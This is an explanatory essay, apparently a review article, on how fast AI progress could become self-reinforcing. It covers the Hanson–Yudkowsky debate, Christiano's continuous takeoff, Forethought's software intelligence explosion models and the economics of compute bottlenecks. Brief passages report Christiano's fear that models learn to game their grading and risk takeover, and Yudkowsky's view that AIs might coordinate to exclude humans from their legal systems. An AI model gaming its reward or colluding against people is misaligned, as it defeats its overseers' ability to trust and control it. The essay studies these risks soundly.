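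Hanson replied that economists had tested their ideas about growth on many cases, while Yudkowsky had made up his own. A reader of Hanson's blog suggested that economists could easily model a local explosion, and the two sides could then argue about the model's inputs. Cunningham and colleagues have since built growth models in which AI improves itself, though the most important inputs are still in dispute.

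### Why he expects many parts and little architecture

Hanson's question rests on his view of intelligence as a system's average ability over many mental tasks. Each task draws on many modules, the specialised parts that evolution or programmers have refined. A system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so one that is much better at innovating across that range would need much better versions of thousands of them. Hanson thinks a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons and rockets could not come close to producing that many improvements.

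People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign of some more general ingredient. Hanson answered that modules alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a mind has 100 modules whose quality is unrelated, and each task uses a random 50 of them. Any two tasks will share about 25 modules, half of what each one uses, so people's scores on them will have a correlation of about 0.5. The pattern is therefore compatible with both views.

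Hanson had worked as an AI researcher for nine years, until the mid-1990s, and had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. He says that getting many details right matters much more in most big systems, and that researchers mostly rediscovered variations on old designs. Yudkowsky takes nearly the opposite view, listing among his positions that intelligence is "mostly about architecture" and that architecture is "mostly about deep insights". His model example is the Bayes net, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, which lets a program reason from evidence. In 2014, after a reader pointed him to section 3.9 of Yudkowsky's report, Hanson commented that it confirmed that architecture was Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting one project to grow much faster. Hanson's research experience, however, is weak evidence about designs that nobody had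 tried by the mid-1990s.

Hanson also drew support from the career of the AI researcher Doug Lenat. Yudkowsky thought Lenat's program Eurisko had a more promising architecture than any other AI system, but Lenat concluded from it that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge. He went on to build Cyc, a huge store of hand-entered facts, which Hanson admired. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges that Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, since modern language models are far more capable and need nothing from it. That is fair, but it applies mainly to facts that people enter by hand. Language models also hold an enormous amount of content, which they learn from text, and a small team with a clever design but little text and few chips could not have built one.

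Hanson also argues that AI successes tend to come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale. If most good ideas become practical only when hardware gets cheaper, every project that can afford the new chips can use those ideas at about the same time. In a longer list from *The Age of Em*, which Muehlhauser reproduces, Hanson adds that researchers propose new architectures less and less often, that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and that intelligence is not vastly more useful in research than in other work. A reader of Muehlhauser's post objected that the works Hanson cites support much weaker claims than the ones he makes, and Muehlhauser agreed.

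Hanson compares someone who believes in a local explosion to a person in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. That person might imagine a blacksmith creating industry alone and using it to rule everyone else. Industry actually needed thousands of inventions, and thousands of people in thousands of places to use them. A reader replied that no blacksmith took over the world, but Europe more or less did. Whether the comparison is reassuring therefore depends on whether an AI company is more like a blacksmith, a country or a continent. The largest AI companies now have much greater resources than a blacksmith did, including thousands of employees and a sizeable share of the world's AI chips.

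Another reader objected that a large change may not need any new parts. Malcolm McLean reorganised world trade around the shipping container, although ships, lorries and ports already existed. But the example partly supports Hanson, because containers changed world trade only after shipping firms agreed on standard sizes and ports installed new cranes, which took many companies many years.

Hanson makes an exception for brain emulations, which are detailed computer models of particular human brains. An emulation that almost works is of little use, so its value could jump when a project fixes the last fault. The first project to succeed would also copy the scanned person's knowledge and skills instead of building them up, so Hanson's argument about thousands of separate improvements would not apply.

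### How uneven innovation is

Even if Hanson is wrong about modules, progress could still arrive in small steps. He claims more broadly that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that a few big advances rarely account for most of the value. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he gives the example of the best locomotives at each date since about 1800. Their speed and energy efficiency rose somewhat unevenly, but the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total rise.

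Hanson also uses citations as evidence. When researchers divided each paper's citation count by the average for its discipline and year, the counts were distributed in much the same way in most disciplines. A paper with 100 citations where the average is 10 is therefore about as rare as one with 500 where the average is 50. Hanson reasoned in 2018 that if AI research progressed through unusually large advances, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers, and he expected that they were not.

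He noticed a gap in this test himself. The most important paper in each field might attract a similar share of citations however large its advance was, so the citation curves could match even if the advances differed in size. He thought this unlikely and suggested looking at patents as well. Thresholds are another problem, because small steps in research can add up to a sudden jump in what a system can do. The scientists who built the first nuclear bomb made many small improvements that produced no explosion on their own, and then the yield went from nothing to about 20 kilotons in one test. If several projects are taking the same small steps, though, the jump gives the first of them only a short lead.

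Hanson accepts nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as exceptions to the rule. When Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, as evidence that AI progress is lumpy, Hanson replied that a single big earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how big earthquakes usually are. Two big advances in a row, he said, would be stronger evidence. He told AI Impacts that he could also change his mind if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and especially if human brains turned out to differ from those of other primates in some important part of their architecture.

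### The price of keeping a discovery secret

Software teams usually sell access to their improvements, which pays for their next projects and lets customers build on what they buy. A project that isolates itself can stop others from using its gains, but it gives up this income, and Hanson asks how it would then keep growing.

Yudkowsky was less worried about secrecy. He told Hanson that his core argument would still hold if the rise in capability took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years was hard but "hardly unheard-of". The Manhattan Project, for example, stayed hidden from the public for about three years. But it had government funding and didn't need customers, and Soviet spies still passed on its designs.

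Kaj Sotala's summary in the debate book puts Hanson's estimate of the chance of a sudden local explosion at less than 1 percent and Yudkowsky's at more than 10 percent. By 2023 Hanson had lowered his to much less than 1 percent. One reason he gave was that the scenario requires an advance that is very lumpy, improves many kinds of abilities, and is kept secret by a single project for a long time, and that each of these properties is rare. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, all three would occur together once in a thousand cases. But they may not be independent. As a reader pointed out, a technique for self-improvement would probably be both lumpy and broad. If those two properties always came together, the chance would be one in a hundred.

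### Separate services or one general system

In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson discusses a report by the engineer Eric Drexler, who expected advanced AI to take the form of many narrow services, often from different firms. One service might translate and another might test software. Learning a new task would be separate from doing it. AI would still help build better AI, but no single system would improve itself.

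Critics thought one large system would beat such a collection. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expected services to come first, because structured designs need less computing power. He predicted a single system would later outperform them at most tasks, since in image recognition and language, networks trained on a whole task had already beaten programs that engineers had assembled from parts. Another critic argued that many complex tasks don't divide neatly, and that one system would be more efficient than several services that need similar abilities. Peter McCluskey, whom Drexler had partly persuaded, worried that if people had to check every step of a search for a cancer cure, the cure might come hours or months later than one from a single autonomous system.

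Hanson compared the critics to Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to end in a few giant monopolies. Economists have studied why firms make some things themselves and buy others. Firms tend to make what they must coordinate closely with their main decisions. Without such reasons to make things themselves, smaller firms are usually more efficient. Hanson also called it a vast exaggeration to conclude from current machine learning that much more capable systems would have little internal structure.

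Hanson's critics were mostly right about the form AI products would take. A single language model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions, jobs for which companies used separate programs in 2019. Developers add structure around these models, such as search tools and teams of agents that divide up the work, but the same general model usually handles most of the reasoning. This counts against Hanson's picture of thousands of modules that programmers must improve one by one. It counts less against his conclusion that progress will stay spread across many projects, because several companies sell general-purpose models of similar ability. Combining many skills in one system has not so far left any of them without close rivals.

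### Hanson's position since 2019

Hanson's view of who will lead has hardly changed. His Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) describes the likeliest future as "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply many AIs and the best in each area have many similarly able competitors. Change could be rapid without coming in large jumps, as in the industrial revolution. An Econlib blogger who had read the 2008 debate agreed that superintelligence would come gradually and from many places, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

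Because Hanson expects AI to come in many small steps, he thinks people can wait to prepare until they have real systems to study. In *Foom update*, Hanson (2022) notes that people in the year 1000 could have done little to work out how to control cars or international courts. He thinks people would have to start now if AI were to arrive in one lump, because even an average wait of two hundred years would mean a 0.5 percent chance of it arriving next year.

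Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that AI able to do nearly everything was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He badly underestimated the pace, since general-purpose models were doing professional programming and research mathematics within a few years. His mistake about timing does not show that one project will run away. But he based the forecast on the pace of earlier AI research and the disappointments that followed earlier booms, and its failure is a reason to trust his case for spread-out progress less where it rests on the same kind of evidence. In a 2023 post, he again relied on long-run economic trends. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to that post, rejects this way of forecasting AI.

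### Christiano's argument from competition

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on modules. He argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. Many companies will be trying to build the slightly worse AI because it would already be very valuable, and it will have changed research and the economy before the better one arrives. In this scenario, a project whose AI does research ten times as fast as people would be competing with rivals whose AIs do it eight or nine times as fast. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the rivals are mostly unaided humans.

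Christiano called this a "slow takeoff", though it is slow only compared with the one Yudkowsky described. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, around six times the recent rate. Change would be fast but continuous, and AI would have large effects earlier than in a sudden takeoff.

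His argument would still hold if one network could learn everything, as long as several companies could train such networks. It depends on strong competition and on second-best systems being nearly as useful as the best. In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, he said that small ideas rarely have a big impact without a lot of further work. The more people have already searched an area, the more confident he is that doing much better will take many improvements, and he thinks this holds very reliably in big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors. Yudkowsky took him to mean that an important secret could stay hidden only in a tiny industry, and only if the invention was worth almost nothing by itself.

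Some simple ideas do go unused for a long time. People had both wheels and suitcases long before they put them together, and the "torpedo" baseball bat, which has more of its wood where batters tend to hit the ball, caught on only in 2025. But both industries spent far less on looking for improvements than AI companies do, so these examples do not show that a big, simple idea remains undiscovered in AI.

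A harder problem for Christiano is that a smooth forecast is compatible with a sudden lead. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-ten chance that some project finds an idea that makes AI ten times as efficient. A forecast that averages over the possibilities rises smoothly, but actual efficiency stays flat for several years and then jumps tenfold. To rule out a sudden lead, Christiano has to show that large single jumps are rare, and he relies on much the same record of past industries as Hanson.

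AI's development so far fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. In 2011 Yudkowsky expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. The leading systems have instead come from large companies, after enormous investment. The writer J. Storrs Hall had predicted this in a comment on Muehlhauser's 2016 post. He expected money and talent to pour into AI once people saw that it worked, as they had into aviation after the Wright brothers showed their aeroplane in Paris. A small group could still find something the large companies have missed, but it would now have to beat them with far fewer chips.

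Christiano thinks AI can be dangerous even if progress is continuous. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, November 2026). He fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. If every company trains its models this way, competition between them will not remove the danger.

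Yudkowsky expected that if many AIs shared in a takeoff, they would easily coordinate to cut humans out of their legal systems. Hanson thinks AIs would mostly respect the law for the same reasons people do, which are fear of punishment and the risk that a group that seizes others' property will be targeted next.

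## The case that automated software research feeds on itself

Hanson and Christiano argue from the record of past research, in which progress has mostly come in small steps. Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and Thomas Houlden use a similar record but ask how much progress each unit of research effort has produced. They claim that once AI systems can do AI research, ordinary small improvements may be enough to make progress faster and faster, without sudden leaps or additional chips.

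Eth and Davidson set out the argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is driven by better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. Software means everything except the hardware, including architectures, training methods, the choice of training data, and the programs that let a model use tools or work with copies of itself. Better architecture is therefore one of several sources of progress. Many sceptics expect the feedback to stall while engineers design and build better chips, but a loop that runs on software alone would avoid that delay.

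The argument starts from an AI that can do every task in AI research. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run many copies. In 2025 Forethought estimated that a company could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading model, and expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. The first AIs to do this research might be very slow. If each copy needs thousands of seconds to do what a human expert does in one second, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. But each improvement in the software lets the same chips do more research, which improves the software again.

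### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on two opposing effects, which Eth and Davidson describe with a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones wanted to explain economic growth. In the version for AI, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method halves the compute needed, A doubles. L stands for the amount of research labour. The rate at which A improves is then

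dA/dt = θ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. But some researchers try the same ideas or have to wait for each other's results, so λ is usually below 1. If λ is 0.6, doubling the researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, θ × L^λ × A^(−β). If β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 24 percent for the same number of researchers. Progress therefore slows in a field with a fixed staff, and steady growth requires hiring more and more people.

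If AI systems do all the research, the amount of research labour is the computing power that runs them, C, times the efficiency of the software, A, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives a growth rate of θ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). Because C is fixed, only the last term changes. Better software adds research labour, which raises the growth rate, but the easier ideas are then gone, which lowers it. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, the case that Chalmers called the proportionality thesis.

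Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. After one doubling of efficiency there are twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.52, but new ideas are also harder to find, which multiplies it by 0.76. Growth is then 1.15 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling takes a month, the tenth takes about nine days, and efficiency rises a thousandfold in 5.8 months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would take only 7.7 months. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so at some point β would have to rise and end the acceleration.

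If β is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before. The first thousandfold gain takes 20 months and the next takes almost seven years. Eth and Davidson call this outcome a fizzle, but a thousandfold gain in 20 months is still very fast, so a fizzle could look much like an explosion for the first year.

Setting L equal to C × A is a simplification, because A is defined by the compute needed to train a system, while the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. Forethought assumes that training and running efficiency improve at about the same pace, each doubling roughly every six months. In the equation, every improvement also takes effect immediately, although developers may need months to train a new system.

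### What a doubling of effort has bought

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to software research, or r. It is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, which is the same as λ being greater than β. r is useful because researchers can estimate it from work done by people, before AI takes over any of it. As a rough guide, if effort in a field grows by 10 percent a year and efficiency by 15 percent, r is about 1.5.

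Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, made such estimates for five kinds of software.

| Field | Gain in efficiency | Period | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Doubled every 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Doubled every 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Doubled every 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
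| Linear programming (a method for planning and scheduling) | Doubled every 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| The chess program Stockfish | Rose 55 percent a year | 2013–2024 | 0.8 | Standard error 0.15 |

The estimates for the first four fields measure effort by the number of people who had published on the subject. The ranges are 90 percent intervals, and only the one for logic solvers lies entirely above 1. Each of these four estimates rests on a single observation, the total gain over the period, which is too little to test whether the Jones equation describes the field.

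Chess has much better data, with 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. It also gives the lowest estimate. Erdil and colleagues got about 0.8 from a full statistical model, whereas dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of testing would have given 2.4. The simpler method can therefore be badly wrong, even about whether the answer is above or below 1. Stockfish's progress also included a sudden jump in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

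*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists an estimate by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that puts returns at 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2, for language models, which are closest to the systems that would do the research. This is the best evidence for returns above 1. Like the other estimates, it comes from years when researchers had growing computing power, so some of the progress attributed to their work may have depended on the extra chips.

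Returns in the wider economy look much lower. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply across a range of industries, products and firms. Its central estimate for the US economy implies an r of about 0.32, so research effort has to double about three times for productivity to double once. If AI research had similar returns, progress would slow over time even after the research was automated.

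Their best-known example, however, shows that ideas can get harder to find while r stays well above 1. Doubling the number of components on a chip at the usual pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, or a little over four doublings of effort. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled about twenty times in the first four decades, which suggests an r of nearly 5. Davidson's estimates for computing hardware, which Forethought says may be somewhat too high, are between 5 and 7. Chip research did not cause runaway progress, because a denser chip can't do a chip designer's job. The case for software therefore also depends on better AI software being able to do AI research.

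The low estimate for the whole economy is uncertain. In the American data, research effort and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of figures are worth only about three independent ones for separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a 2025 working paper from the US Census Bureau, uses data on American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and finds that returns to research rose sharply. Bloom's figure is therefore a weak reason to expect low returns in AI, and the software estimates are at least based on the right kind of work.

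### How the estimates become a forecast

The argument depends on the return to AI research when AI does the work and the number of chips is fixed, and none of these numbers measures quite that. In March 2025, Forethought guessed that r was between 1 and 4 under current conditions and between 0.5 and 2 with a fixed stock of chips. The second range is lower because researchers would no longer get more computing power for experiments each year.

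Davidson and Houlden work through the adjustments in more detail in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start with an r of 1.4 for image recognition and double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also lets a company build a more capable model. Improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better tools, raise it to about 4. They then cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have the easy improvements that appear each time they move to a larger scale. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 because they expect returns to get worse as the software approaches its limits.

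The result is just above the threshold, and it depends heavily on judgement. For example, the factor of 2 for capability is based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Without this factor, the result would be 0.6 and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden allow for such errors by using a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

One of the simulation's two other main parameters is how much faster software progress becomes when AI first takes over the research. Forethought imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. Progress would speed up much less, because the AIs would duplicate some effort and have to share the same chips for their experiments. Surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model gave estimates of 10 to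 28 times. Forethought chose a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AIs would already have made some of the easy improvements.

The last main parameter is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They assume that the first AI able to automate AI research takes about 10²⁸ operations to train, while a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. Training could therefore become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. They think it could go far beyond that point, because a brain sees little data for its size, spends most of its time on things unrelated to AI research, and works within biological constraints. In total, they allow for between six and sixteen tenfold gains.

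These figures are mostly guesses, and nobody has seen gains of this size in practice. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of about 700 by 2026, which is not quite three tenfold gains. If further gains were limited to about that much, an explosion would end soon after it began.

Forethought ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. In about 60 percent of the runs, more than three years of AI progress took place within one year, and in about 20 percent, more than ten years did. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, including gains from more computing power. It took about three years to get from GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, to ChatGPT. Yudkowsky had thought that the whole rise might take weeks or hours. Forethought's forecast is much slower,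 but still far faster than anything AI companies or governments have had to deal with.

The 60 percent figure includes cases where progress does not keep accelerating. Software has supplied about half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. An 8-fold speed-up that held steady for a year would be enough. At the median values, progress accelerates very little. Each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before, and r drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling.

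Acceleration matters more in the faster runs. In 41 percent of all runs, three years of progress fit into four months, which requires software to improve at an average of 18 times the recent pace. Only about a fifth of all runs start that fast, so progress must have sped up greatly during many of the runs that reach this average. Someone who doubts that r is above 1 should therefore expect fewer very fast runs, but could still expect a large jump in the pace of research.

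The simulation is conservative in leaving out further chip purchases, which real companies would make. But it also favors faster progress by assuming that nobody pauses to check what the AIs are doing, and that more efficient training keeps improving capability as much as it has in recent years. Davidson and Houlden call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

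### Whether enough beginners equal one outstanding researcher

The Jones equation counts all research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli, of the AI policy institute GovAI, objects that this can't be right for AI research. If the equation held exactly, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. It would also mean that a company could make up for any weakness in its AI by running more copies of it.

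The objection casts doubt on the claim that more efficient AIs provide more useful research labour. If an AI can't come up with good research directions, running twice as many copies may only produce more bad ones. The loop would then need AIs that can do new kinds of work as well as being cheaper to run.

Tadepalli's model therefore divides research into many tasks, such as writing code, designing experiments and choosing what to study. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. The tasks depend on each other, so doing more of one can't fully make up for doing too little of another.

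Suppose AI can do half of the tasks and has unlimited computing power to do them. People move to the other half, so each of those tasks gets twice as much human effort. If no task could substitute for another, research would only double. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli assumes, it could rise about sixfold, but no further until AI learned to do more tasks. Economists call this limit a Baumol effect, in which the slowest-improving part of a process holds back the rest.

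Progress is also limited if AI becomes more capable but not more efficient. An AI that learns to do more tasks has to spread the same computing power over all of them. People can then concentrate on the remaining tasks, but the chips still support only the same number of AI researchers. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

Tadepalli estimates a separate return for each, and both have to be above 1. Efficiency, the amount of work AI can do with the same computing power, has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. The return for efficiency is the ratio of these two growth rates on a logarithmic scale, which comes to 1.07.

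Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation group METR. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the AI completes with a 50 percent success rate. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. These figures give a return of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold.

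The capability estimate is less secure than it looks because this calculation assumes that a research task's length determines how hard it is for AI. Some tasks, such as choosing a good research direction, may be hard for other reasons. If so, a longer time horizon would overstate how much of the work AI can take over.

When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the draws. The ranges only reflect how much published estimates disagree, so this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the draws, which is a more reliable result. Estimates of efficiency growth range from 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year. The lowest estimate leaves out improvements that help more as training runs get larger. If that estimate is the right one for a fixed stock of chips, the return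 to efficiency is only about 0.1, which rules out an explosion.

The new model answers the objection only in part. Within each task, Tadepalli still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, so many poor attempts at choosing a research direction can equal one brilliant attempt. The model also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, which could limit progress even if AI did all the thinking. And in the model AI never takes over every task, whereas Davidson, Eth and Houlden start from the point where it has. People then no longer hold the research back, and the only remaining condition is the original one on efficiency, that λ must be greater than β. Tadepalli's 1.07 and Forethought's 1.2 are then estimates of nearly the same thing, and both are too close to 1 to show whether the condition holds. Cunningham and colleagues, who measured the feedback differently, calculated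 that in 2026 it was still too weak to sustain itself, though it was getting stronger.

These results don't show who keeps the gains. The Jones equation has one A and one L, as if all researchers worked together and always used the best software available. The historical estimates come mostly from fields where people shared their work. Thousands of researchers published their methods for image recognition, and anyone can read and copy Stockfish's code. The estimates therefore measure what a whole field gained from everyone's efforts. A company that cut itself off from this shared work could not assume the same returns. If companies keep learning from each other, an r of 1.2 could just as well speed up ten of them together as one alone.

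## The case that computing power and data hold the feedback back

The loop that Davidson, Eth and Houlden describe depends on research labour, which better software supplies. But AI research also needs experiments, because researchers can seldom tell in advance whether a new training method will help. They have to train a model with it and look at the result. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers and no additional chips, most of them would be waiting to use the chips it already had. This bottleneck is economists' main objection to a software intelligence explosion.

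Davidson sets out this objection and then answers it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). According to the objection, AI researchers could at first get more out of the chips by dropping wasteful experiments. After that, progress on the same chips would slow down however many researchers there were, because each new idea would take more experiments than the last.

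### How a fixed stock of chips sets a ceiling

Economists make this precise with a formula called the constant-elasticity production function. Applied to AI research, it is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and α is the weight on computing power. The exponent ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. If ρ is 0, extra labour always helps, though less than proportionally. If ρ is below 0, the inputs are complements, and labour alone can raise output only up to a ceiling.

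If K is 1, α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.4, then L^ρ equals 1/L^0.4, which shrinks towards zero as L grows. That leaves only the 0.5 from computing power in the brackets, and 0.5 to the power of −2.5 is 5.7. The ceiling on progress is therefore 5.7 times today's pace, even with an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers.

| ρ | Pace with 100 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
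|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15. The value of −0.4 comes from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate that the elasticity of substitution in American manufacturing was 0.7. This elasticity, σ (sigma), equals 1/(1−ρ) and is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. Critics applied the manufacturing figure to AI research and concluded that an explosion would fizzle before software became even ten times as efficient.

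A ceiling would also shrink the advantage of a project with better AI researchers. Suppose two companies have the same chips, but one has 1,000 times today's research labour and the other 100 times. If ρ is 0, the first makes progress more than three times as fast as the second. If ρ is −0.4, it is only 24 percent faster. The ceiling rises in proportion to the chips, so once two companies have more AI researchers than they can use, the one with more chips leads.

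### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into the Jones equation. If σ is above 1, progress still accelerates when λ is greater than β. If σ is exactly 1, λ times labour's weight in the formula must be greater than β, which is harder to meet. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have caused an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

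They then tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Wages rose over these years while computing power became much cheaper. If a company can easily replace researchers with chips, it should respond by buying far more computing power per employee. If it can't, the amount per employee should hardly change.

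In the first model, research depends on staff and raw computing power. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of computing power, a company uses about six times as much computing power per employee. Staff and computing power are therefore strong substitutes, so an intelligence explosion remains possible.

In their second model, researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Those models have grown so fast that each experiment has become more expensive, even though computing power has become cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, as they would if they couldn't do without these experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10. In theory, σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing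 without extra experiments.

The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on the model used. The first model has better data behind it. But if it were right, accounting for the size of the largest AI models should not have changed the result, and doing so reversed it.

Neither estimate is solid. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, which is what the second model is about. It also puts nearly the same quantity on both sides of the equation, which may by itself push σ towards zero. The estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs in 2024 shows how uncertain the ratio is. A wrong ratio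 wouldn't matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe the results of their checks as similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold and would nearly rule out an explosion in their model. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

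### A correction that brings returns below 1

In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill considered the middle case, in which ρ is 0 and σ is 1. This case has no ceiling, but the return to extra labour depends on labour's weight in research. If companies divide their money sensibly between staff and chips, each input's share of spending equals its weight. Ho and Whitfill put computing power's share at about two thirds. With the stock of chips fixed, only labour can grow, with a weight of about one third, so the estimated returns to software research fall to about a third. Their estimate for language models drops from 1.9 to about 0.6, and their central estimates for image recognition and reinforcement learning also fall below 1.

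Davidson and Houlden had made a much smaller correction for the same problem when they cut r from 4 to 3. If they had divided r by three, their final figure would have been about 0.5 rather than 1.2, and their central case would have slowed down rather than sped up.

The figures used in the correction are also weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort partly by counting people who had published in a field. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that a narrow count leaves out neighbouring fields that also drive progress, while a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. For example, language models rely on residual connections (shortcuts between a network's layers), which became popular in image recognition. The alternative of counting staff and chips at AI companies leaves out what those companies learned from universities.

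The equation itself may not hold once AI does the research. It implies that infinite labour would produce infinite progress in a finite time, but even the best researchers have to wait for experiments to finish.

Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments on AI research itself. A company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measure how much less the teams with less of it discover. Researchers could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions, such as using AI agents in place of the human teams. An even cheaper option is for a company to ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either input alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, the two are complements. The most useful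 tests would be at the scale of the largest models and would cost as much as training one, so only a few companies could run them.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks factories are a poor guide to AI research. In the data behind the economic estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would raise it by a factor of many thousands. The estimates also reflect the effect of adding workers, rather than making them cleverer or faster. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times.

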